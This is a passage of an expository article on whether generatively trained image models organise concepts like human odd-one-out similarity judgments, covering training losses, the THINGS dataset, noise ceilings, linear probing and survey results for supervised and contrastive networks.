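# Do generatively trained image models organize concepts the way human similarity judgments do?

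## The question and the three ways of training an image model

Representational alignment is the degree to which an artificial neural network and people agree about which things are alike. Researchers often study it with triplets of pictures, asking which of the three is the odd one out. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. With a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the answer is obviously the candelabra, but with a knife, a table and a candelabra, people can reasonably differ. With enough answers, researchers can map which things people treat as similar. The question is whether networks trained to generate images organize things more like people do than networks trained to label images or to tell them apart.

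A network takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list. The list for a given image at a given layer is the network's representation of that image. It may contain about two thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the cat and the dog are closer to each other than either is to the candelabra, the candelabra is the network's odd one out. Saying that a network "sees" the triplet as a person does means only that its odd one out is the same as the person's. The network's concept geometry is the pattern of which concepts, among many, lie near each other and which lie far apart.

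These distances affect how learning about one concept carries over to others. Suppose someone adds a simple read-out on top of the representation, a weighted sum trained to be high for cats. If dogs lie close to cats and candelabras lie far away, dogs will tend to score high too, but candelabras need not.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) summarises an old dispute in psychology over whether human similarity is a distance at all. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that it is not, because people's judgments depend on context and are asymmetric. People may find A more like B than B like A, while a distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1986 that geometry fits human judgments very well if each dimension is stretched or shrunk to suit the context. The odd-one-out task avoids part of the problem by averaging over contexts. In *Dimensions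 underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, the similarity of two images is the probability that people keep them together as the third image varies. A concept geometry built this way will miss whatever is peculiar to a single context.

### What each kind of training rewards

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at some task. None of the losses below contains a term for whether cats resemble dogs. How the network organizes concepts is a by-product in every case, so it is an open question which loss produces the most human-like organization.

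A **supervised model** learns to predict labels that people gave to images. The standard collection, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. For each image the network outputs a probability for every category, and the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p(y | x)

where x is the image, y is the label a person gave it, and p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to that label. The loss is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right answer. Suppose it gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat". The loss is then the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "dog" or to "candelabra". Cats may still end up near dogs, since fur and four legs count as evidence for both labels, but the loss does not reward this directly. A label also leaves a great deal out. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in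 Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, object that it often reduces a rich image to one concept from a fixed list.

A **contrastive model** needs no category labels. It learns to place matching pairs close together and other pairs apart. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a matching pair is two altered copies of one photograph, each with its own random crop, colour distortion and blur. The loss for a pair is

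L = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where i and j are the two copies, s is the cosine similarity of their (further transformed) representations, k runs over every copy in the training batch except i itself, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily the closest wrong candidates count. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, each pair has 8,190 wrong candidates. A photograph of a different cat is one of them, and the loss pushes it away just as it does a candelabra.

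Human choices still affect what the model learns, because people choose how the images are altered. Chen and colleagues observed that crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little else. Distorting the colours prevents this. It also makes exact colour a poor guide to which crops match, so a representation trained this way may discount colour where people would use it.

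DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, rewards stability across views of one image, as SimCLR does, but it uses no wrong candidates and so is strictly speaking non-contrastive. A "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that received a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep both networks from settling on one output for every image. One keeps any single output dimension from dominating, and the other keeps the output from becoming uniform.

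CLIP uses captions instead of second views. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches, and training raises the similarity of the N true ones and lowers that of the rest. Captions let human concepts influence the image network directly. Images with similar captions have similar targets, so if people write about cats and dogs in much the same terms, training should make the network represent them more similarly. Human vocabulary also influenced the choice of images, since the team searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, starting from words common in the English Wikipedia.

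A **generative model** learns the distribution of images itself, meaning which arrangements of pixels are likely and which are not. Diffusion models do it by removing noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, each training step takes an image x, picks a noise level t at random from 1 to 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise ε to get xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. The number a falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, where practically nothing of the image is left. The denoising loss is

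L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

the squared difference between the noise that went in and the network's estimate of it, ε̂. Estimating the noise and estimating the clean image are equivalent tasks, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, because either one together with xₜ gives the other. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network over and over.

Removing low levels of noise hardly involves concepts, since neighbouring pixels mostly determine what each pixel should be. At high noise levels, only a rough layout survives, and the estimate with the lowest expected error is an average of all the images that could be under the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. Estimating that average accurately requires something like general information about what pictures contain.

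Variational autoencoders and masked autoencoders, which are older or simpler, also count as generative here. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Its training maximises a lower bound on the probability the model gives to the data. A masked autoencoder, described in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), hides about 75% of an image's patches and learns to fill in the missing pixels from the rest.

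### Why generation might help, and why it might not

An identity that Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) use in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* shows what separates labelling from generating:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The left side is the log-probability of an image together with its label. Supervised training fits the first term on the right, the log-probability of the label given the image. Generative training fits the second, the log-probability of the image itself. A network could label every photograph correctly without modeling the second term.

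The hope for generative training is that the second term forces a network to find the structure of the world. OpenAI's *Generative models* (2016) expressed this hope by quoting Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand". It also pointed out that the ImageNet photographs, shrunk to a standard size, take up about 200 gigabytes, while a typical generative network of the time had about 100 megabytes of weights, so the network had to store regularities instead of the pictures themselves. Storing the general form of a furry four-legged animal once, with variations, presumably takes less space than storing cats and dogs separately, and the two would then share much of their representation. A tradition in vision science also supports the idea by treating human perception as inference under an internal model of the world. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, an early image generator, provided some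 evidence, as better samples went with better features for classification.

The compression argument is suggestive, but it shows only that a generative model must find the regularities that save the most storage, not that people sort things by the same ones.

Most of the information in an image is detail that people ignore when they judge what kind of thing it shows. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) notes that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label from 1,024 categories contains ten. A model could get those ten bits wrong with little effect on a loss that counts all of the bits. Ho and colleagues found that when their diffusion model encoded an image exactly, more than half of the bits described differences too small to perceive.

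In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether the features that help a model reconstruct images also help it recognise what is in them. They took a set of small photographs, kept only the components that explain the most variation in pixel values, 90% in total, and trained a classifier on the result. It reached 45% accuracy. When they kept only the components that explain the least variation, 20% in total, accuracy rose to 55%. So the content that matters most for reconstructing these images is less useful for recognising what is in them, and autoencoders learned it first. This conflict mostly disappeared for images without backgrounds. They also found that networks with the same reconstruction error could range from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-category recognition test, so a good reconstruction score is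 weak evidence of how a network has arranged its concepts.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for autoencoders that rebuild an image from a compressed code, hiding parts of the image can help while adding Gaussian noise, the kind that diffusion models use, does not. This result may not fully apply to diffusion models, which work differently and whose designers have taken steps to avoid wasting capacity on detail. The simplified loss of Ho and colleagues gives less weight to the lowest noise levels, where the task is mostly restoring fine texture, and in their model large-scale features appear first during generation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first compress images with a separate autoencoder that discards imperceptible detail, then train the diffusion model on the compressed version, which leaves it more capacity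 for what they call the semantic content.

There is also direct evidence that diffusion models represent more than texture. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, split each representation into a part that stays stable when the image is altered or noised and a leftover part that does not. Images close together in the stable part tended to be related in meaning, while those close in the leftover part often looked unrelated. The stable part was most dominant at intermediate noise levels, which also gave the best classification. It seems that a diffusion model can contain human-relevant structure and still score badly on raw distances if the leftover part outweighs it. Classification is also a weaker test than similarity, because a network can distinguish cats from dogs perfectly without placing them closer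 to each other than to a candelabra.

### Why alignment theorists care, and a confound

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and some of its theory depends on whether machines come to organize concepts as people do. One hope, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many kinds of learners, including people, converge on the same summaries of the world. Another is that people could teach an AI system their values by pointing to concepts it already has. This would be much harder if the system's nearest equivalent of "harm" or "person" covered different cases. Generative models are an interesting test because they can be trained without human category labels. If a model trained only to produce images organized concepts as people do, that would be some evidence that the organization comes from the world rather than from labels. The evidence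 would be weaker if the model had also learned from captions.

Many generative models have been trained with text. Rombach and colleagues built a mechanism that feeds text into the middle layers of a diffusion model, and the well-known text-to-image systems depend on it. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Stable Diffusion with a second text encoder and a main network three times as large as before. If SDXL turned out to be more human-like than its predecessors, the extra text or the extra size could explain the difference, but the denoising objective could not, because all the versions share it.

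Comparisons between training objectives are usually confounded because the models also differ in their data, size, architecture and use of text, as Chang Ortega and colleagues complain. A typical supervised model has learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs, and a typical image-text model from hundreds of millions of captioned ones. The image-text models that Muttenthaler and colleagues compared were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images. They found that a network's agreement with people depends heavily on its objective and its training data, but hardly at all on its size or architecture. Differences in data and text are therefore more worrying than differences in size and architecture. Even SimCLR, trained on ImageNet without the labels, learned from photographs that people had collected category by category.

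## How human similarity is measured and how a model is scored against it

To find out which kind of training brings a network closest to people, researchers need a record of what people find similar and a rule for scoring networks against it. Much of the research uses THINGS, a large collection of odd-one-out answers about everyday objects.

### The THINGS triplets

THINGS covers 1,854 object concepts, all concrete nouns for things people can easily identify in a photograph, such as tools, animals, foods, vehicles and body parts. Participants see a triplet of unlabeled photographs side by side and pick the odd one out. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) told participants to focus on the object in each picture, but didn't tell them how to decide which one was odd. The median answer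 took 2.8 seconds, and participants earned ten cents for every twenty answers.

The 2020 release contained 1.46 million answers from 5,301 crowd workers. The 2023 release has 4.70 million from 12,340 people, after the team removed about 15% of the answers because workers had responded too fast, repeated themselves too much or reported their age inconsistently. There are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even the larger release samples only 0.4% of them, and nearly every triplet in it has only one answer.

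*How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the 2020 release, points out that such a small sample is enough only if people's concepts vary along far fewer dimensions than there are objects. A small sample does seem to be enough. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) collected answers to every possible triplet of 48 objects, each from a different category. They then predicted the similarities between these objects with a model fitted only to triplets that never contained two of the 48 together. The predicted and observed similarities correlated at 0.90.

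### Why a perfect score is about 67%

People often disagree about which object is the odd one out, and this limits how well any model can do. To measure the disagreement, the THINGS team collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. Suppose that for a knife, a table and a candelabra, 15 people pick the candelabra, 6 the table and 4 the knife. A model has to commit to one answer. The best it can do is pick the candelabra, which agrees with 60% of people. The noise ceiling is the average of this majority share over all the triplets:

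ceiling = (1/N) Σₜ maxᵢ pₜ(i)

where N is the number of triplets and pₜ(i) is the share of people who picked object i in triplet t. For the 2020 data it came to 67.22%, give or take about one point.

This method slightly overestimates the ceiling, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge, because it scores the same answers it used to find the majority. If 25 people all guessed at random, the most popular object would still get about 43% of the votes on average, by a rough calculation, although the true ceiling would be 33.3%. The error is much smaller when people have clear preferences. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) avoids it by predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other 29 people who judged the same triplet, and reports a ceiling of 67.8%. Hebart and colleagues' later estimates range from 67.7% to 68.9%. The choice among these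 figures hardly matters for comparing networks.

When people saw the same triplet a second time, they gave the same answer about 86% of the time. Memory probably helped, since as few as 16 other triplets came in between. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be between people who each have fairly stable views. A network that reached the 67% ceiling would therefore have matched something like the majority opinion, and few individuals may have exactly that concept geometry.

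### Other ways of asking

The most direct alternative is pairwise rating, in which people rate the similarity of two pictures on a numerical scale. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) compared such ratings for six sets of 120 images with the representations of five networks. They also argued that behaviour is worth using even though networks can be compared with brain recordings, because human similarity judgments contain detail that cannot be recovered from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

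Muttenthaler and colleagues mention two weaknesses of ratings compared with triplets. Different people may use the rating scale differently, and they may not have conscious access to how similar two things seem to them. In the triplet task, they only need to choose the odd one out. But each choice carries very little information, so THINGS needed millions of them.

Multi-arrangement collects more data per trial. People drag pictures around a circular arena on a screen so that similar things end up close together, and arranging 20 pictures yields 190 distances. A screen has only two dimensions, so one arrangement cannot represent all the similarities among the pictures. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants repeated the task with different numbers of objects until their arrangements reached a preset level of consistency. The datasets are small.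 Muttenthaler and colleagues used one with 118 images and another with 144, each arranged by 20 people. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* used 92 images and averaged the judgments of 16 people into one table.

These methods differ in what they measure. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) had 100 people complete each of eight similarity tasks. For natural photographs, tasks based on reaction time mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and choice tasks, which include odd-one-out judgments, captured both. A network that organizes images by appearance alone could therefore do fairly well on one task and badly on another. Whether a study finds a network human-like depends on which task people were given.

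### From similarities to a score

To score a network on THINGS, researchers feed it the same photographs and record its representation of each. They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair of images in a triplet:

s(a, b) = (xₐ · x_b) / (‖xₐ‖ ‖x_b‖)

Here xₐ and x_b are the two lists of numbers, the dot stands for multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow from the origin. If a person kept images i and j together and rejected k, the network agrees when s(i, j) is larger than both s(i, k) and s(j, k). Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, write odd-one-out accuracy compactly as

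accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[s(i, j) > s(i, k) and s(i, j) > s(j, k)]

where the sum runs over the N triplets and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.70, cat and candelabra 0.30, and dog and candelabra 0.25. Its odd one out is the candelabra, so it scores a point if the person also chose the candelabra. It would score the same point if the similarity of cat and dog were only 0.31, because accuracy doesn't measure how close the decision was.

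That makes accuracy a poor target for fitting, because a small change in the network's numbers usually changes nothing. For fitting, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

p(i and j stay together) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))]

In the example, the three exponentials are about 2.01, 1.35 and 1.28, which add up to 4.65. The probability that the candelabra is the odd one out is then 0.43, against 0.29 for the dog and 0.28 for the cat. These probabilities are close together, even for such an easy triplet, because cosines always lie between −1 and 1. Dividing the cosines by a small constant, called the temperature, before taking the exponentials spreads the probabilities further apart. With a temperature of 0.1, the candelabra gets 0.97. The temperature does not change which image has the highest probability, so it has no effect on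 accuracy.

A score computed this way, with nothing fitted to human answers, is a zero-shot score. A **linear probe** gives the network more help. It multiplies every representation by the same matrix W, which can stretch, shrink, rotate and mix the network's numbers, and it uses the similarities of the results, s(i, j) = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ). Researchers choose W to minimise

−(1/n) Σ log p(the pair the person kept together) + λ‖W‖²

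over n human answers. The first term rewards making those answers probable. The second discourages large entries in W, with λ setting how strongly.

A hypothetical network with only two numbers per image illustrates what a probe can do. The first number is 1 for animals and −1 for other things, and the second is 3 for a dark background and −3 for a bright one. A cat in the dark is (1, 3), a dog in the sun is (1, −3) and a candelabra in the dark is (−1, 3). The cat and the candelabra have a cosine of 0.8, while the cat and the dog have −0.8, so the dog is the zero-shot odd one out. A probe that shrinks the second number to a tenth of its size makes the cat and the dog the closest pair, because the network already encoded the distinction people care about but the background outweighed it.

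With a representation of two thousand numbers, W has four million entries, about as many as there are answers in the 2023 release, so a probe could memorise many of those answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects into two separate groups, fitted W on triplets from one group and tested it on triplets from the other. Avitan and Golan note that a strong penalty on the size of W can push a probed score below the zero-shot score, and they used a penalty that pulls W towards changing only the overall scale of the representation.

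For multi-arrangement and rating data, which have no triplets, the usual method is **representational similarity analysis** (RSA). It makes a table of the similarities of all pairs of images according to people, makes another according to the network, and correlates the two:

RSA = corr(S_human(i, j), S_network(i, j)) over all pairs i < j

For 118 images, representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two lists of 6,903 similarities, one from people and one from the network. Muttenthaler and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the similarities, so it doesn't matter if the two lists use different scales. A value of 1 means that both lists put all the pairs in the same order, and 0 means no relation. RSA values and odd-one-out accuracies are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

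Raw accuracies are easy to misread, since 50% sounds like failure and is in fact about halfway from guessing to the best possible score. A simple way to correct for this is

rescaled score = (score − 33.3) / (67.2 − 33.3)

which gives 0 for chance and 1 for the ceiling. An accuracy of 45% becomes 0.35, and 50% becomes 0.49. Each raw point is worth about three rescaled points, so gaps between networks that look small may not be. There is a precedent in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), which reports its own accuracy of 63.97% as 89% of a chance-corrected ceiling. Most papers give only raw accuracies, so rescaled figures for their networks come from this formula and not from the papers. If the true ceiling were 68.9%, a score of 50% would become 0.47 instead of 0.49.

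### Turning the answers into readable dimensions

Millions of answers are hard to interpret, so two methods reduce them to a short list of properties. Zheng and colleagues introduced the first, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding). It starts by giving each object 90 random non-negative numbers, one for each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the softmax turns similarities into predicted choices. If the cat and the dog each had a 2 on some dimension and shared nothing with the candelabra, their dot product would be 4, the other two pairs would have dot products of 0, and the predicted probability of rejecting the candelabra would be 96%. The method then adjusts the numbers to make the human answers as probable as possible, while a penalty on their sum pushes them towards zero. Dimensions that don't improve the predictions enough to offset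 the penalty shrink towards zero. With the first 1.45 million answers, 49 dimensions remained, and a typical object had nonzero values on only 14 of them.

Because the numbers cannot be negative, properties can add to similarity but not cancel each other out, which seems to be part of why people can interpret the dimensions. One dimension is high for animals, another for food, and others for things that are metal, wooden or red. The method was not given these categories. The dimensions also predict judgments from other experiments. For example, the objects close to a category's average tend to be the ones people call typical, with a median correlation of 0.55, although this relation was absent for animals.

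Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), introduced by Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), estimates an uncertainty for each number as well as a value, and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects reliably have it. On the full THINGS training data then available, VICE was about as accurate as SPoSE (63.8% against 63.7%), but it needed about 44 dimensions rather than 52 and found more consistent dimensions from one random start to the next. With a tenth of the data or less, VICE performed clearly better than SPoSE.

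The number of dimensions depends on the data and the method, so neither 44 nor any other count should be taken as the number the human mind has for objects. SPoSE found 66 in the 4.70 million answers, partly by splitting old dimensions, such as one that had mixed plants with the colour green. *Similarity-based representation factorization* got almost the same accuracy from the same data with 35. The labels are also interpretations, made by one member of the THINGS team who named all 66 dimensions by looking at the objects that scored highest on each.

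SPoSE and VICE model the similarity judgments themselves and do not take images as input. Each method fits a table of numbers to people's answers about a set of concepts, such as "cat", and has no entry for a picture of something outside that set. Their 64% score is therefore not comparable to the scores of image networks. They are useful as a cleaned-up version of the human concept geometry, which researchers can use to identify the kinds of property that a network misses.

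### How much context matters

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity is too flexible for a single definition, and Tversky objected to treating it as a distance partly because it depends on context. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people given a tomato, milk and a table might pair the tomato with the milk because both are food. Given a tomato, milk and wine, they might instead pair the two drinks. Given a tomato, lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. If similarity shifts like this, it may seem unfair to score networks on one fixed list of numbers per image.

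The success of SPoSE suggests that context is a limited problem, at least for THINGS. SPoSE also gives each object one fixed list of numbers, so the third object in a triplet never changes the similarity of the other two, yet it gets about 89% of the way from chance to the ceiling. A fixed geometry can accommodate most of the tomato's behaviour because the tomato can be high on both food and redness, and the other objects in the triplet determine which of these decides the choice. Any further effect of context falls within the remaining 11%, which also includes errors from limited data. Context therefore can't explain most of the gap between the ceiling and networks that score much lower than SPoSE.

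Context has a larger effect when the task shows it to people. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* used an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Each triplet combines the two chosen images with one rejected image, and the central image serves as context. One triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context rejects the dog, presumably because the other two are vehicles, but people reject the canoe when the central image is a deer.

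To capture this, the researchers let the context image c change how similarity works:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are representations after a fitted linear transformation, and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the representation of the context image. A_c sets how much each direction counts, much as in Nosofsky's account. This model was compared with a version that kept the linear transformation but ignored the context, using three networks and variants of them that other researchers had already adjusted to human judgments. Including context raised accuracy in all six cases, by 7 to 10 percentage points. For SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.2%, while its unmodified representation scored 47.1%.

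Part of this gain probably comes from how the researchers built the triplets. The odd one out is always an image that the participant did not choose as similar to the central one. A model with access to the central image can therefore find the answer by checking which image resembles it least, without any change in how the other two relate to each other. The paper warns that this construction may introduce regularities. The construction also assumes that two images similar to a third are similar to each other, which participants were never asked to judge. Still, the result shows that a network's fixed distances can miss something predictable about human judgments. I would not assume that the gain of 7 to 10 points applies to THINGS, where there is no fourth image to set the context.

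### What the answers leave out

The THINGS database has at least 12 photographs of each concept, but the odd-one-out task used only one. People who judged "tomato" were therefore judging one picture of a tomato, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that people sometimes group two objects just because both pictures are very red. Averaging over many triplets does not remove this effect, because every triplet that includes a concept shows the same picture of it.

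Random triplets also rarely test fine distinctions. Three objects drawn from 1,854 are usually as loosely related as a beetle, an abacus and a bison, so a network can do well using broad divisions such as animal and tool alone. The larger release helps somewhat. When Hebart and colleagues used it to predict people's similarity ratings within single categories, such as animals or vehicles, predictions improved on seven of eight datasets, though the correlation rose by only 0.04 on average. A later dataset called Levels tests coarse and fine distinctions separately.

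THINGS contains only objects with common names in American English. It leaves out actions, relationships and abstract ideas, which include most of the concepts that matter for human values. It also has gaps among visible things, such as materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the triplet method to 600 photographs of materials and, from 1.8 million judgments, found 36 dimensions, many of them about texture and how surfaces reflect light. A network could match people on objects and still organize materials quite differently.

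In the VICE paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and that the dimensions may reflect biases common in that group. A chef, for example, might sort foods differently. A network that matches these answers therefore matches one population's quick judgments of pictures, and showing that the same geometry holds for people in general would take more data.

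### Zero-shot and probed scores answer different questions

A zero-shot score shows whether the network's own distances resemble people's. A probed score shows whether a linear transformation can extract the information needed to reproduce human judgments. In the example with the dark and bright backgrounds, the network's own distances do not resemble people's, but a linear transformation can extract the needed information. The zero-shot score is more direct evidence of whether generative training by itself leads to a human-like concept geometry, while the probed score is more relevant to whether people could adapt a network to their own concepts with little effort.

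Probed scores are also a poor way to distinguish between networks, as Avitan and Golan showed in a simulation. They fitted a linear probe to the THINGS answers for each of 20 networks, then used one of the probed networks in place of the human population to generate synthetic answers, with as much random variation as real people show. Next they fitted new probes for all 20 networks to the synthetic answers and checked which network best predicted held-out answers. The network that generated the answers should have predicted them best, but it did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often scored highest when a different network had generated the answers.

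The problem was worse for networks whose geometry the probe had to change a lot to fit human judgments. Other networks could then often predict the synthetic answers better than the network that had produced them. Giving every network the same number of adjustable entries in W did not help, so that number was not the cause.

Avitan and Golan also tested comparisons between kinds of training. They added ten networks, mostly trained on images and text, and checked only whether the winning network had the same type of training objective (supervised, unsupervised or image-text) as the true source. With 4.2 million triplets, it did 73.7% of the time. So even if the human mind resembled one of these types, a comparison of probed scores could point to the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Human vision is presumably not identical to any of these networks, which makes the real problem harder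 than the simulated one.

More rigid scoring identifies the source better but predicts human answers worse, and zero-shot scores are at the rigid end. Zero-shot scores still depend on choices such as which layer to read and how to compute similarity. For supervised ImageNet networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better result from two layers, the final category scores and the layer just before them. Which layer did better depended on the training objective. They also used cosines instead of dot products because cosines nearly always did as well or better. Diffusion models can be read at any layer and any noise level, and the best score from dozens of combinations is more likely to be high by chance than a score from a single standard layer.

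## Surveys of supervised and contrastive models

The easiest way to compare kinds of training is to download pretrained networks and score them all against the same human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with nearly 80 networks. Most were supervised models trained on the ImageNet categories, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Seven were trained on the ImageNet photographs without labels, and ten on images with captions. The largest supervised model, ViT-G/14, was trained to label about three billion images from JFT-3B, a private collection with roughly 30,000 categories. None of the networks was a generative model, so their scores serve as a baseline for generative models.

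### Better classifiers do not agree more with people

Across the whole collection, how accurately a network labels photographs had little relation to how closely its groupings match people's. ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy correlated at only r = 0.099. For example, AlexNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet test photographs correctly and scores 50.5% on THINGS, while the vision transformer ViT-L/16 labels 75.1% correctly but scores 37.0%, not far above chance.

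The team also built triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad categories, taking two images from one broad category and the third from another. On these triplets, models' accuracy at finding the odd one out had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers therefore tend to do better at the task when broad categories determine the right answer, so the triplet format does not explain the THINGS result. People judging THINGS must be using something in addition to broad categories.

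Here is a selection of the scores. The last column rescales the zero-shot score so that 0 is chance and 1 is the noise ceiling.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | Probed | Zero-shot, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | supervised | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 76.9% | 51.0% | 56.1% | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 77.7% | 38.3% | 50.5% | 0.15 |
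| ViT-G/14 | supervised, JFT-3B | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% | 0.61 |
| SimCLR | contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% | 0.41 |
| MoCo-v2 | contrastive | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% | 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | contrastive, captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 0.40 |
| Barlow Twins | two views, non-contrastive | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% | 0.27 |
| SwAV | two views, non-contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% | 0.26 |
| RotNet | predicting rotation | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% | 0.19 |
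| Jigsaw | reordering pieces | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% | 0.18 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to separate the effects of objective and architecture by comparing smaller groups of networks that differed mainly in one or the other. Sixteen architectures trained with the same supervised loss differed by up to nine points in ImageNet accuracy but hardly at all on THINGS, where Inception-V1 scored 50.4% and the much stronger NASNet-L scored 51.7%. The number of weights in a network had no visible relation to its score.

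Changing the loss made more difference. Two versions of ResNet-50, with ImageNet accuracies of 77.6% and 77.9%, scored 45.8% and 52.8% on THINGS. The lower-scoring version used label smoothing, which trains a network to give every wrong category the same small probability. This trains the network to treat "dog" and "candelabra" as equally wrong answers for a cat, so it could plausibly weaken how well the network captures resemblances between categories. The higher-scoring version computed its category scores from cosines, which the odd-one-out test also uses. Both models are supervised, so scores differed by seven points within one of the kinds of training that this comparison is meant to distinguish.

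The training data mattered too. ViT-G/14, trained on three billion images, had the best zero-shot score. But EcoSet, another photograph collection, did not help, though it was meant to bring networks closer to human perception. After probing, an AlexNet trained on EcoSet scored 51.3%, against 53.8% for one trained on ImageNet. The main findings about objective, data, architecture and size also held on the two multi-arrangement datasets.

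### Learning without labels

The seven networks trained on ImageNet without labels all use the ResNet-50 architecture, so they are the survey's closest thing to a controlled test of training objectives. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are contrastive, meaning they learn to pull the representations of two views of one photograph together and push those of other photographs away. Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg also learn from two views of one photograph, but they do not push other photographs away. Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage the dimensions of a representation from encoding the same information, and SwAV sorts views into clusters.

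These three models labelled ImageNet photographs more accurately than SimCLR and MoCo-v2 but agreed less with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that training a network to contrast an image with non-matching ones makes it agree more with people. This is a little surprising, because for a photograph of a cat, the contrastive loss pushes away other cats as well as candelabras.

Jigsaw learns to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and RotNet learns to predict an image's rotation. Both did poorly on THINGS, as they do on ImageNet. They are not generative models, because neither models the distribution of images. But like a masked autoencoder, they learn from the layout of single images without comparing views, so their scores are weak evidence that models trained this way match human similarity judgments poorly.

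With probing, SimCLR catches up with the supervised ResNet-50, which suggests that its representations already contained the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do. Barlow Twins also improves, but ends up slightly below RotNet.

### What probing recovers, and for which concepts

The image-text models gain most from probing. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores below AlexNet before probing and almost seven points above it afterwards. All the image-text models and ViT-G/14 reach between about 60% and 61.5%, while VICE, the model fitted directly to the human answers, reaches about 64%. On the rescaled measure, these scores are roughly 0.8 and 0.9. Because image-text training sets of very different sizes gave nearly the same result, Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data would close the gap. The comparison also favours VICE because it has a fitted entry for every object.

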